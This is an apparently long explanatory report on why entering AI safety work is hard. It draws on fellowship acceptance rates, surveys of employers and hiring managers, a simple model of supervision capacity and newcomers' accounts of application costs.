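Personal judgement by experienced researchers is also noisy. In *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, Chan (2023) argues that newcomers take rejections too seriously. In a comparison included in the post, an anonymous senior researcher listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021 who already cared about AI safety. The researcher guessed how promising each person had seemed at that first meeting, on a ten-point scale, and then rated how promising they seemed now.

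The average rating rose by only 0.05 points, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points, which is large given that most ratings lay between 5 and 8. The two people who now looked most promising had seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average" when the researcher met them.

The researcher reconstructed the first ratings from memory, knowing how things had turned out, and took them only half seriously. Hindsight probably makes the early impressions look more accurate than they were. But some of the change is real, because people improve or lose interest, and no interviewer could have foreseen all of that. The comparison is one person's recollection, but it is consistent with the MATS ratings, which come from dozens of mentors.

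Chan's post also describes successful researchers who had bad early results. Chan applied for OpenAI internships in 2017 and 2018 and got no interview either time. Beth Barnes, who was running an evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center when Chan wrote the post, thinks she probably missed the normal coding-test threshold for a bootcamp she attended. These cases show that a poor early result can be misleading, but not how often, because people who gave up after a rejection had no later success to report.

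### One person's chances

Other programmes release less information than MATS. Anthropic says more than 200 people have taken part in its Fellows Program since early 2025, but an acceptance rate can't be calculated without the number of applicants. SPAR takes more people per round than MATS. For one recent round with over 80 projects, it planned to accept more than 200 people. Blank cells in the table mark missing figures.

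| Programme and round | Applicants | Admitted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2022 | roughly 100 (implied by the rate) | 31 | 33% |
| MATS, winter 2023–24 | | 63 | |
| MATS, summer 2025 | 1,454 completed applications | about 106 | about 7% |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 offers | 5.7% |
| SPAR, autumn 2025 | | | 13–33%, depending on how many projects a person applied to |
| SPAR, one recent round | | over 200 planned | |
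| Anthropic Fellows Program, since early 2025 | | over 200 | |

The rates in the table count different groups of applicants. The 7% for summer 2025 excludes people who started the MATS application but didn't finish it. Including them gives Kidd's 4.3%. The 5.7% for 2026 counts everyone who submitted the first form, so it is more comparable to the 4.3%, and MATS may have become slightly easier to enter between the two summers. The 2026 rate would be 16% if it counted only applicants who reached mentor review.

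These rates don't measure a person's chance of ever getting a fellowship, because people can apply more than once. If someone applied five times, with an independent 5.7% chance each time, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − 0.057)⁵, or about 25%. MATS runs three rounds a year, so even someone applying only there could make five attempts in less than two years.

But the attempts aren't independent. Someone who applies in January and again in June has the same degree and most of the same experience, and a weakness that counts against them at one programme will often count against them at the next. The 2026 scores give an idea of how much this matters. Suppose that applicants on the empirical track stay in the same fifth of the scores each time, and that ranked applicants are equally likely to get an offer whichever fifth they're in. After five rounds, someone in the lowest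 fifth would have about a 3% chance of at least one offer, the invented engineer about 27%, and someone in the top fifth 69%. The average combines applicants who will probably get in if they persist with a much larger group who probably won't unless something about their application changes.

SPAR's figures show the same pattern within one round. Mentors there judge each project application separately, and SPAR encourages people to send many. In autumn 2025, 13% of those who applied to one or two projects got a place, compared with 20% for three to five projects and 33% for six to ten. The chance of a place rose with the number of applications, but more slowly than it would have if the decisions were independent. If people in the first group sent 1.5 applications on average, each application had about a 9% chance. Someone who sent eight would then have a 52% chance of getting a place if the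 decisions were independent, which is well above the actual 33%. The later applications may also have been to projects that suited the person less well. And those who applied to ten projects may already have been keener or better prepared, in which case the extra applications helped even less than the figures suggest.

The same people also apply to several programmes, which makes the field look harder to enter than it is. If 2,000 people all applied to the same five fellowships, and each fellowship had 120 places, each would report an acceptance rate of 6%. But if nobody could hold two places, 600 people would get in, or 30% of applicants. If the fellowships ran one after another and kept choosing the same people, fewer would get in. The real figure depends on how much the applicant lists overlap. To find it, programmes would have to compare their lists and count people instead of applications.

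## Why entry-level jobs are scarce, according to employers

Most employers in AI safety say they have the money and the work for more researchers, but not enough experienced people to supervise beginners. The fullest account comes from MATS Research, the non-profit that runs the MATS fellowship, for which John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. They worked at AI companies, non-profits, for-profit safety firms, think tanks, government bodies and foundations.

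MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and most of the interviews were about technical work. Teichman's report summarises impressions and gives hardly any counts, so readers often can't tell whether three people made a point or twenty. MATS also has a stake in the answers, because it supplies employers with people whom senior researchers have already supervised.

### From few supervisors to few openings

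According to the interviewees, a senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the mentoring gets worse. Hiring a beginner therefore takes time from an organisation's best people, even if the organisation can easily afford the salary. So organisations hire people who need little supervision, usually researchers experienced enough to choose their own direction and contribute straight away.

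Employers have so little time to spare that a bad hire is a serious problem. They therefore rely on having worked with the candidate themselves or on a calibrated reference (a recommendation from someone whose standards they know). Interviewees trusted this evidence more than credentials, job interviews and even publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

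Newcomers struggle to get hired because known researchers want people who have already worked with a known researcher. Fellowships are the main way around this, since a mentor watches each fellow work for months. But interviewees said three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. Some wanted to observe candidates for longer. Others suggested four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce less research.

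Some larger organisations could have supervised more staff, but internal headcount rules kept them from hiring. In governance, where MATS held fewer interviews, employers mainly lacked candidates with direct experience of government, which people can't get from reading.

Two other surveys of employers broadly agree with this account. In BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, the main difficulty was finding people who could lead work independently and who cared deeply about AI risk. A few impressive projects could substitute for years of professional experience. In *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, Barnes (2025) reports that several organisation leaders named the same few programmes as good preparation. The field is so small that the three surveys probably reached some of the same people, so they confirm the account less strongly than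 three separate samples would.

Job adverts are a useful check on what managers say in interviews. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. About four of them (6%) were open to people early in their careers, meaning that the title included a word such as "junior" or "fellow" or the advert asked for no more than two years' experience. Another 46% had an explicitly senior title. The count leaves out the frontier AI companies and any organisation without a machine-readable list of vacancies. It also misses unadvertised jobs that employers fill through their networks, which are probably even harder for outsiders to get.

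### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

MATS sorts researchers into three types. It first described them in *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (yams and Jones, 2024), a report on 31 anonymous interviews from the winter and spring of 2024.

Iterators are strong experimenters who work quickly through an existing research programme. Connectors link theory to experiments and start new lines of research. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful as managers and communicators who help others get more done. In work on chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, a Connector might propose reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent, Iterators would test when this fails, and an Amplifier would manage a team of ten Iterators.

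In 2024, AI companies and organisations with fewer than ten staff mostly wanted Iterators. Those with 10 to 30 staff wanted Amplifiers even more than Iterators, because their founders could no longer manage everybody. Hardly any were looking for Connectors, since small organisations usually form around one Connector's idea and don't need a second person with a different one. A commenter objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. This is a good objection, because the interviews could not measure demand from organisations that did not exist yet.

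The 2024 report was more encouraging for beginners than the later one. It said that even inexperienced Iterators could contribute a lot to teams with many experiments to run, and that small organisations wanted some experience but not necessarily much. yams and Jones tested the common claim that the field mainly lacked research leaders and found it only partly true, mostly at mid-sized organisations. By the end of 2025, the shortage of senior people was the central finding. The two rounds covered different sets of people, and only the second included governance, so some of the change may come from who was interviewed.

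When a reader asked how the 2024 report had held up, Teichman said the three types still made sense but the emphasis was shifting. AI companies still want Iterators, but they expect AI to take over much of that work within a few years, so they are looking for Iterators who have exceptional research taste or can also do some of a Connector's work. Most of the technical organisations he interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years.

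In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd instead expected Amplifiers to be the type most in demand within a year or two, though Iterators still had the most openings at the time. MATS hasn't systematically checked its earlier findings, and the interviewees in 2024 disagreed about what the field would need later, so neither forecast is a safe basis for planning a career. Both forecasts, though, are for roles that beginners are unlikely to fill, since people usually learn to manage a team or choose good research questions by working in the field for some time.

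### Jobs that companies fill from inside

Frontier AI companies separate safety research from implementation. Researchers test new methods, and implementation staff build them into the products. A change that makes a model produce less harmful text, for example, must not make it worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. According to MATS Research, people can't study implementation outside the companies, and it takes senior software engineering skills that usually come from years in industry.

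The companies mostly fill these jobs with engineers they already employ, who know the systems and the production standards. Fellows have a better chance of getting a research job, particularly if they have specific expertise such as testing language models. A safety team at a frontier company can therefore grow partly through internal transfers, without giving outsiders many openings.

### A simple model of supervision

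A made-up example shows how a shortage of supervisors could limit the field. Suppose that there are 100 senior researchers, that each trains two juniors over three years, and that a quarter of the juniors then become senior. If *S* is the number of seniors, *k* the number of juniors each one trains and *p* the share of juniors who become senior, then:

Seniors after three years = *S* × (1 + *k* × *p*) = 100 × (1 + 2 × 0.25) = 150

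The field can train 200 juniors in the first three years and 300 in the next three, however many people apply. If the number of applicants for the first 200 places rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the acceptance rate falls from 20% to 2%.

The result depends heavily on *k* and *p*:

| Juniors per senior | Share who become senior | Seniors after three years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 150 | 14% |
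| 3 | 25% | 175 | 21% |
| 2 | 50% | 200 | 26% |
| 5 | 25% | 225 | 31% |

The model gives employers a reason to be selective, because doubling the share of juniors who become senior does more for growth than training three juniors at a time instead of two. If each senior took four juniors but only 10% of them became senior, the field would gain 40 seniors instead of 50. A larger pool of applicants could help a little by giving employers better people to choose from, but only if selection is good enough to find them, and the admission records suggest that it is only moderately good.

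A ratio of two juniors per senior may be too low. In a comment on the 2024 report, its author estimated that one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators. Kidd, on The Cognitive Revolution, said that some people at OpenAI manage 10 to 20 others, and he believed that one person on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18 reports. Managing that many people is not the same as training beginners, though. According to Kidd, many people who have done a moderate amount of retraining don't get hired because teams this flat need recruits who can soon lead research or manage others.

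The model also leaves out people who quit and senior people who arrive from universities or other industries. Kidd said that Anthropic's team was tripling every year and that the non-profit FAR.AI was doubling. No team could grow that fast by training its own beginners, so both must be recruiting people who learned to do research elsewhere. These recruits add to the field's capacity to supervise only if they come from outside AI safety, because moves between safety organisations leave the total unchanged.

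### Whether mentors are really scarce

MATS's records suggest that the field is not short of supervisors. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 fellows, when MATS had planned for about 80. By winter 2026, it was accepting only 27% of mentor applicants.

These figures suggest that the number of places limited MATS in winter 2024–25. Twelve advisers rated the would-be mentors out of ten. MATS generally accepted those who averaged 7 or more, and accepted some who averaged between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research. It chose these cutoffs partly to end up with about 80 fellows. With more places, it would presumably have accepted more mentors or given each one more fellows.

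More places would not cost a huge amount by the standards of the field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving, which has granted more than $205 million since January 2024. At the rates for autumn 2026, a fellow's stipend and computing budget come to about $30,000 for ten weeks. The other 143 fellows whom mentors wanted would have cost up to $4.3 million at those rates, plus housing, offices and staff.

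Kidd thinks the main problem is the quality of mentors. He says strong mentors seem to be much rarer than strong fellows, and that mentoring has a high barrier to entry. If he is right, most of the 87 could have supervised somebody, but adding the lowest-rated ones would have given fellows weaker training and less useful references. The evidence for this is weak, because the ratings record only what advisers expected of the mentors, and nobody knows how fellows would have done with the people MATS turned down.

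Researchers also disagree about which mentors are good. One commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* claims that MATS has replaced nearly all the mentors who were working on the real problems with people working on easy ones. The advisers evidently disagreed, and a different set of advisers might count more or fewer mentors as "strong".

Employers could still be right that they are short of supervisors. A MATS mentor volunteers for one round and gets a fellow whom MATS screens, funds and helps to manage. An employer has to supervise a junior for years and deal with the consequences if it goes badly. The same researcher could reasonably want two fellows in the summer and refuse to hire a junior in the autumn. But the 223 requests show that many researchers will supervise beginners when somebody else takes on the cost and the risk.

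### Too little talent or too little capacity

People in AI safety disagree about whether the field lacks talented people or the capacity to employ them. Kidd said on The Cognitive Revolution that there will always be jobs for the best people. He reports that hiring managers have money and clearly need staff, but find that applicants don't meet their standards. Zurek's estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 fellowship graduates in 2026 far exceeds the number of new jobs, which supports the view that the field lacks capacity.

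These positions are closer than they sound because the bar depends partly on how much supervision an employer can offer. Someone who needs two hours of guidance a week to do good work is below the bar at an organisation that can spare only ten minutes. Many of the people interviewed in 2024 wanted about 50 Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them, and only one or two Connectors. From this and the range of research programmes, one of the report's authors concluded that each programme could probably absorb more than 100 Iterators if it weren't short of managers and, to a lesser extent, money. This supports the capacity explanation, at least for that time.

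*AI safety undervalues founders*, which Kidd wrote with the help of ChatGPT, argues that new organisations would create much of the missing capacity. It says that "deployed research talent" is growing only 1.25-fold a year, while applications from would-be mentors are growing faster. The growth rate for mentor applications is uncertain, because the version on one forum gives 1.5-fold and the EA Forum version gives 2.2-fold.

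Kidd blames status and money for the lack of founders. Researchers get more prestige and often better pay than people who start organisations, and grantmakers have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of new groups. He wants funders to invite proposals for new organisations, and career advisers to treat founding one as a normal path. He admits that the essay contains "a lot of hot takes" with less support than he would like, and that he has a conflict of interest as a founder. A founder of Apollo Research, who also warns readers that he is biased, similarly argues in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that existing organisations grow too slowly to use the available talent.

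A commenter on Kidd's essay replied that large organisations such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind can already take in plenty of people, so anyone who just wants the field to grow could help them do it, though he thinks this growth would often be harmful. He also expects young people who are encouraged to found something "in AI safety" will mostly end up making training environments to sell to AI companies. Kidd said he knew of only two such start-ups from the safety community, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. The commenter pointed out that this business had only recently become very profitable, so the low count may not last.

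Whether new organisations would help also depends on where their founders come from. Kidd says that someone starting a non-profit research organisation needs a lot of research experience and very credible references. Such a person could usually supervise juniors at an existing organisation too. If she leaves one to start another, the field gains no supervision capacity at first. It does gain some if she previously worked alone, was kept from hiring by her employer's headcount rules, or comes from another field.

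New organisations are also unlikely to absorb most fellowship graduates soon. The 67 technical organisations in the September 2025 count had an average of nine researchers each. If 1,000 of the 2026 graduates wanted a job in the field, employing them would take about 110 new organisations of that size and between 100 and 200 managers, with each managing five to ten people. Incubators can't produce that in a year. But a dozen new organisations of average size would add about 100 jobs, close to the roughly 130 that the whole technical field adds annually.

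Experienced people are also scarce outside research. Kidd names shortages of founders, field-builders and grantmakers as the main limits on growth. A funder with too few grantmakers may not have time to review a new organisation's proposal, even if it has the money and the founder is good. This would slow job creation, much as a lack of research supervisors does.

### How AI changes the work of juniors

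Some teams at frontier companies told MATS Research that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. They were moving towards AI agents that build whole product features without help. Experienced engineers got much more out of these tools because they could spot and correct the AI's bad designs. Junior engineers often accepted the AI's output and built tangled code that somebody later had to rewrite.

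Interviewees expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years, and research taste, strategic judgement, dealing with people and directing AI systems to matter more. They thought automation raises the standard beginners must meet, even though it makes programming easier.

These are managers' observations and predictions, not measurements of how juniors perform with and without AI. They date from late 2025, and the tools have improved since. Better tools could ease the problem by producing less bad code for juniors to miss, or worsen it by leaving juniors less to do.

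Kidd is more optimistic about young applicants. On The Cognitive Revolution, he said that AI tools are reducing how much technical skill people need to contribute, and that young people may be especially good with the tools because they use them constantly. He added that some companies had started to allow AI assistance in coding interviews. He and the interviewees could both be right, because a beginner can now run an experiment that would once have needed an engineer, but an employer has less reason to pay a beginner for it if a senior researcher can have an AI agent do the same.

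The shortage of junior vacancies in June 2026 fits the managers' prediction, but doesn't show that AI caused the shortage. There is no comparable earlier count, and employers would have advertised few junior jobs anyway if they lacked supervisors.

If automation reduces junior hiring, it could also make senior researchers scarcer later. In the model above, cutting the number of juniors per senior from two to one halves the number of new seniors after three years, from 50 to 25. AI tools could offset this, but only if they saved seniors enough time and employers used it to train more people instead of doing more research.

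## Unclear first steps and the cost of trying, according to newcomers

Newcomers to AI safety often report that they can't tell what to do first and that they put in months of unpaid effort without learning whether they are getting closer to a job. The evidence comes from three interview studies and several personal accounts. Nobody has interviewed a random sample of newcomers, so the evidence explains how people get stuck better than it shows how many do.

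### Capable people who are hard to assess

For *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, Chris Leong spoke to about 16 people around the time that MATS took its first fellows. Many ran or planned programmes for newcomers, and a few were newcomers themselves or had given up. Leong warns that this wasn't a random sample. Some were people Leong wanted to talk to anyway, and Leong was reluctant to take up very senior researchers' time. The interviewees disagreed so much about what the field should do that Leong found the interviews hard to summarise.

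JJ Hepburn of AI Safety Support, who advised newcomers and introduced them to possible mentors, said that some good people fail to get in because they are "capable, but unassessably so". They may understand the research well, but they can't put "I read Less Wrong a lot" on an application (LessWrong is a forum where much of the field's discussion takes place). The usual way to become assessable was to get a bachelor's degree, a master's in machine learning and then a doctorate, which took many years. Each step depends on the one before, so someone who comes 53rd when there are 50 places misses out on a credential and looks weaker at the next attempt, despite being about as good as the person who came 50th.

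Hepburn had seen this in his own hiring. After advertising a job, he talked to applicants, including some he had rejected, and changed his ranking as a result. One application might mention belonging to a group that the person had founded. Another applicant had assumed that Hepburn would look them up online. This is one employer's anecdote about one job, but it shows how a written application can leave out what the employer wants to know.

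Other interviewees talked more about risk. Toon, who had run a now-defunct project called RAISE, thought he was in a perfect position to try research but didn't want to "waste 6 months on getting nowhere". He thought people need an hour or two of guidance a week and a way to pay their bills. Richard, who had once had funding for AI safety research and then left the field, called money the biggest barrier. Adam Shimi, who coordinated mentors for AI Safety Camp, pointed out that a year away can damage the career someone would return to. He added that people in France take fewer risks because their jobs are more secure than American ones.

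Several of these people wanted to start projects for newcomers, so they had an incentive to believe that newcomers needed help. Leong similarly argues that the idea of growing the field was almost bound to be popular, whether or not it was right, because so many people were trying to get in.

### What recent entrants report

Around 2023, a clinical psychologist interviewed 14 people who had recently joined the field, most of them 6 to 18 months earlier. Only two had a financially stable job in AI safety, although many had applied for numerous fellowships and posts. Almost all said the field was hard to navigate, especially those from unusual backgrounds such as psychology or product management. Nearly half had nobody around them who shared their interest. Almost everyone who lived outside the United States and Britain mentioned this problem, and some thought they would have to move.

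Two in 14 is weak evidence about newcomers in general. Even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 2 to 43%. This sample was not random, because most interviewees belonged to a Slack group for people interested in AI alignment, and the psychologist had asked for people who would talk about their problems. Many people who change careers also need more than a year to find a stable job.

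The interviewees could explain why they were confused. One wanted to work on interpretability but didn't know which projects would be useful, and thought the only people qualified to advise worked at a handful of organisations such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Interviewees praised 80,000 Hours' career advice and the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, but both could take only some of the people who applied. A number of interviewees also said that people in the field were very willing to help, so the difficulty may be mostly that there are too few experts to advise everyone who wants it.

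Nearly half of the interviewees described anxiety or depressive symptoms, from mild to debilitating. The psychologist linked these mainly to the belief that AI may destroy humanity. Several people had stopped making long-term plans or doubted whether to have children. These results don't show that looking for work in AI safety makes people ill, although doing it alone probably doesn't help. Two people in Leong's interviews did see a connection. One found trying to enter the field demoralising and had received hardly any feedback, and the other thought that people trying to enter would benefit from a mental health referral system.

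### Experienced professionals and unfamiliar signals

Two professionals who were trying to move into AI safety published two rounds of interviews in 2026. The interviews were mostly about "generalists", the field's word for people who work in operations, management, communications and similar roles.

In the first round, 12 of about 20 organisations replied. By publication, there had been seven interviews, including two with the same person, and one written answer. Most participants said or implied that organisations usually find generalists through personal connections. They disagreed about what to look for. Some put commitment to reducing AI risk first, because skills and background knowledge can come later. Others put professional competence first and assumed that anyone willing to accept the field's pay and uncertain prospects was committed enough. One leader of a small research organisation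 said that hiring wasn't among its main problems.

The second round covered 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field and 7 people who led organisations or matched candidates with jobs. The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years in areas such as technology, law, government and healthcare. Thirteen called the move into AI safety the most complicated career change they had ever made.

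Most of the 18 professionals interviewed came forward because of the first article, which had asked readers what made their transition "harder than it needed to be", so people who got in easily had little reason to reply. The interviewers didn't separate those who had succeeded from those who were still trying. They admit that their position makes them likely to see a gap, and they may have a further interest in finding that gap because they are now testing a possible solution to it. Many of the professionals wanted jobs outside research, so their experience may differ from that of someone applying to MATS.

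Newcomers' account of how the barrier works is more persuasive, because people on the hiring side confirmed important parts of it. Five of them described questions about a candidate's values that in practice tested familiarity with the community, such as which events and programmes the person had attended and whether they used the right vocabulary. People learn these things mostly by spending time with others in AI safety. Three organisations said they had trouble interpreting credentials from elsewhere. One person who screened candidates for employers had instructions to look for taste and judgement, but no shared definition of either.

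Candidates described the same problem, and nine said they didn't know which signals mattered. One had tried presenting their career differently depending on whether an organisation seemed to care more about commitment or competence. Another, with ten years in product management, heard that building something would show initiative, but nobody could say what kind of project would count or who would value it.

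A public health worker with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, heard from several people that former government employees are too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety. Yet the governance employers MATS Research interviewed were short of people with government experience. Both reports can be true, because people in the field want different things, but a candidate then can't know whether to emphasize government experience in an application or play it down.

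### Why nobody agrees on the first step

Newcomers find it hard to know what to do first, partly because AI safety includes several different kinds of work. A bootcamp in machine-learning engineering is a sensible start for someone who wants to run experiments, but not for someone who wants to write proofs or study liability law. Beginners often don't know enough to choose between these kinds of work. One newcomer, who had wanted to care about the field but felt put off by it, couldn't work out how much programming the different jobs required. While reading about the basic ideas, this person kept wondering, "Am I just dumb, or is this poorly explained?"

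The reading material is scattered over forums, personal blogs, social media and news sites. Logan, whom Leong interviewed, had funding to study another researcher's work and still found the Alignment Forum hard to read. Each post linked to others he seemed to need to read first, and he found it hard to judge which were worth his time. But most of the 14 recent entrants had no trouble keeping up with important news, so this problem may mainly affect people who want to understand the research in detail.

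The best first step can also depend on the month, because programmes typically run once or twice a year and accept applications for only a short time. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a personal guide for people outside the usual hiring routes, notes that many winter programmes had already closed their applications by October. It recommends filling in expression-of-interest forms when nothing is open. Someone who doesn't know about these application periods could finish a course in October and conclude that the field has no places.

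Unlike medicine and law, AI safety has no qualification that every employer recognises. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026), OpenAI doesn't require particular academic credentials for its Safety Fellowship, but does ask for letters of reference. This is more open than requiring a doctorate, but newcomers still have to find people who know their work well enough to recommend it.

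An interviewee in the 2026 study suggested learning from the Presidential Management Fellowship, a former US government entry scheme. Graduates in any subject took one national assessment of writing, analysis and communication. Every federal agency recognised a pass, and those who found a post then had two paid years to see whether the work suited them. AI safety would struggle to copy this because its dozens of independent employers would first have to agree on what to test.

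Advisers often tell newcomers to write in public. Marais (2026), in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, doubts that this is a good use of time for someone who works in a field like operations. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, agreed in a comment. He thought applicants should instead give clear evidence that they are good at the job they want, and a blog post doesn't do that for most jobs.

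West also explained why employers find it hard to state clear requirements. If he puts "senior" in a job title, talented young people don't apply. If he invites anyone who can do a certain task, he mostly selects for self-confidence. If he asks for people who have already done it, he leaves out those who could learn. And if he relies on friends' recommendations, he never hires outside his own circle.

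A commenter on *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline* argued that if an experienced researcher tells a newcomer what to do, the newcomer will probably repeat that researcher's approach, and the field loses the chance of a new one. But telling the newcomer to think independently usually leads to less original work than either of them hopes. This problem matters most in theoretical work, where researchers don't agree on the right approach. It is a weaker excuse for vague advice about learning to code or applying for a job.

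The advice newcomers collect is often correct but general. For *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)*, Madeleine L (2026) gathered suggestions mainly from one-to-one conversations at a conference in Oxford. She thinks they basically come down to "Do things. Ideally with other people", because this corrects one's views quickly. She treats the suggestions as possibilities to test, which is reasonable, since the advisers don't have good data either. For *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek collected everything he could find about hiring in the field in late April 2026. On many questions, the only sources were outdated or unreliable.

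### Hours spent applying

One organisation in the 2026 study received 670 applications for a single special projects job. Reading each one once, at five minutes each, would take about 56 hours. If each applicant spent four hours applying, the total was 2,680 hours, nearly 50 times as much. One interviewee said employers spend only 30 seconds on a CV, which would make the ratio ten times larger.

The two interviewers made a similar estimate. If 500 people each spend four hours applying for one job, the 499 who don't get it spend 1,996 hours in total. Even if AI tools wrote 90% of the applications with almost no human effort, the other 50 applicants would still spend 200 hours, or five working weeks. These numbers are only an illustration, and some of the time isn't wasted, because people can reuse an answer or learn something by writing it. But five interviewees said that applications take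 much longer than employers claim, and the estimate leaves out later stages of hiring.

For an individual, the expected cost depends heavily on the chance of success:

Expected hours per offer = hours per application ÷ chance of an offer

If each application takes four hours and has a 5% chance of success, a person can expect to spend 80 hours per offer. At a 0.1% chance, that rises to 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. The first person should keep applying, while the second should probably do something else first. But both will usually start with a string of rejections. Even the stronger candidate has a 60% chance of having no offer after ten applications.

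Feedback would help people find out which position they are in, and seven interviewees named it as one of the main things the field could improve. Candidates can't learn from a bare rejection whether they lack a skill, described their experience badly or applied at the wrong moment. One hiring manager regularly sees at least 20 candidates in a round who look qualified to advance, so if there is one job, at least 19 of them get the same answer as applicants who had no chance. Hepburn knew people who applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, received no feedback and decided never to apply again.

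Individual feedback for 670 people would be expensive, but there are cheaper options. One organisation has tried giving common reasons for rejection to everyone who dropped out at the same stage. At Triplebyte, a recruitment company where Leong had worked, a separate team of writers turned interviewers' notes into feedback. It is harder for applicants to give feedback to organisations. One interviewee kept quiet about a bad hiring process because the organisation was also a reference and was in close contact with other possible employers.

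Hiring can take months for applicants who get past the first screen. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. These included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a work trial, which was more than the interviewee would have expected for a higher position in another industry. Another interviewee spent weeks on applications and tests, then found that the final interviewer didn't know the earlier work.

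Employers have reasons to test people carefully. They have few senior staff who could supervise a weak hire, and AI has made written applications less reliable. A recruiter described candidates who couldn't discuss the experience on their own CVs. In one organisation, people with impressive operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. This is a reason to use work tests, but it doesn't justify spreading them over eight months or having a final interviewer who hasn't seen the results.

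A commenter on Marais's account proposed hiring someone "reasonably good" for a three-month trial instead of spending three months on recruitment. This could save many hours of applications, but it would move much of the risk to the candidate, who might have to leave a secure job for the trial. The arrangement would suit freelancers and unemployed people better than someone with a family and a permanent job.

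### People with less money, time or access

The former editor of Russian-language media who called the pathway inaccessible argues that the barriers for people like him reinforce each other. A grant for living costs doesn't provide contacts, which don't help someone who has no free evenings to produce work worth showing them. So programmes that remove one barrier may make little difference to a person who faces four.

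He thinks an unfamiliar degree is among the easier problems, because a good public project can partly make up for it. A lack of contacts is harder to overcome alone. Many of the main conferences take place in the United States or Britain, and remote tickets mostly give access to the talks, which are often available later. The conversations that lead to projects and recommendations happen in person. Travel grants exist, but he considers them easier for students to use than for mid-career people.

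Language can also affect how others judge a person's reasoning. AI safety forums reward writers who state their assumptions and say how confident they are in each claim. Someone from a tradition that values drawing ideas together confidently may be mistaken for a poor reasoner because they write differently, and writing in a second language adds to the risk. Nobody has tested this, for example by asking employers to rate the same argument in two styles, but it is plausible because several employers admit that they have trouble assessing people with backgrounds outside the field.

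Marais had fewer of these disadvantages. She is a freelance web designer who became worried about AI in late 2025. She took a course on effective altruism, spoke to two career advice services and followed their advice closely. For six months she treated her paid work as a side project while she redesigned websites for two AI safety organisations without pay. By June 2026 she had some promising leads but no paid contract in the field, although advisers had repeatedly told her that it needed her skills.

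Many of the people who replied to her told similar stories. One had been unemployed for 15 months and had spent more than six of them looking for an operations job in AI safety or another high-impact field. Another described a mentor who was leaving because she had to earn money for her family. People who comment on a post about a difficult transition are likely to have had one, so the replies can't show how common such difficulties are.

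The interviews probably understate the cost for people without savings, because those people may never start and so wouldn't appear in a study of people who are trying. Three professionals in the 2026 study said they could afford the change but knew others who couldn't. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while they had families to support. For seven, continuing no longer seemed sustainable. Five had started building their own organisations or services, and three were considering it.

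Samples of volunteers contain too many frustrated people compared with those who got in easily, and too few people who left early or never began.

### Getting in without machine-learning experience

The route into the field is sometimes much shorter. One applicant joined MATS in autumn 2026, in a stream run by OpenAI's safety team, with no machine-learning experience on his CV. He hadn't attended a top university, and he thought he had done poorly on several parts of the application. He scored 435 out of 600 on one coding assessment, which seemed low compared with the scores other people reported online. He believes he got an interview mainly because of his essay, which described a proposed experiment in detail.

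But he had much more experience than an ordinary beginner. He had co-written two mathematics papers, one with a well-known researcher, and was first author of a paper on automated planning. He was interning at a major technology company and had a place on a master's course in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon. His admission fits the MATS scoring formula, which gives the most weight to research skills. It suggests that a strong researcher from a related field can get in without a history in the community, but it isn't strong evidence about how people without research experience would fare.

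Eight of the nine streams he applied to rejected him, as did OpenAI's Safety Fellowship and another programme, Astra. If he had applied only to those, his account might have been very different. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg describes reading one mentor page after another and applying mostly without success, despite having won some research assistant jobs before. Neither case is measurably typical, but people who read only one of them will misjudge their own chances.

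The successful applicant spent 35 to 40 hours on MATS and thinks that 24 would be enough for someone similar: 2 on the first form, 4 on tests, 12 on essays and 6 on preparing for interviews. Combining these hours with the number of people at each stage in summer 2026 gives a rough total for a whole round:

2,203 × 2 + 804 × (4 + 12) + 519 × 6 ≈ 20,400 hours

That is about 160 hours for each of the 126 offers. The real total could be higher if people took tests before the main cut, or lower if most wrote faster than he did. Either way, MATS seems to take far fewer applicant hours per place than a job that attracts 500 people, because it rejects most applicants after a short form and one application can lead to any of more than a hundred places.

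### Comparison with other fields

None of the interview studies compares AI safety with another field that many people want to join, and some of what newcomers describe is common elsewhere. Semafor's *Some job seekers have worse odds than Harvard applicants* reports that Deel, a payroll company, received 1.3 million applications in a year and hired 2,900 people. That is about 450 applications per hire, close to the 500 to 670 in the AI safety examples. So many applicants and high rejection rates don't by themselves show that AI safety is unusually closed.

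The length of hiring and the attention to community signals may be more unusual, but the evidence is only people's recollections of other jobs. Someone with experience in regulated financial services wrote that employers there treat a bad hire as a normal cost of business and worry more about leaving a post empty. A proper comparison would track similarly qualified applicants for jobs in AI safety and in fields such as academic research or public policy, and record the stages, hours and outcomes.

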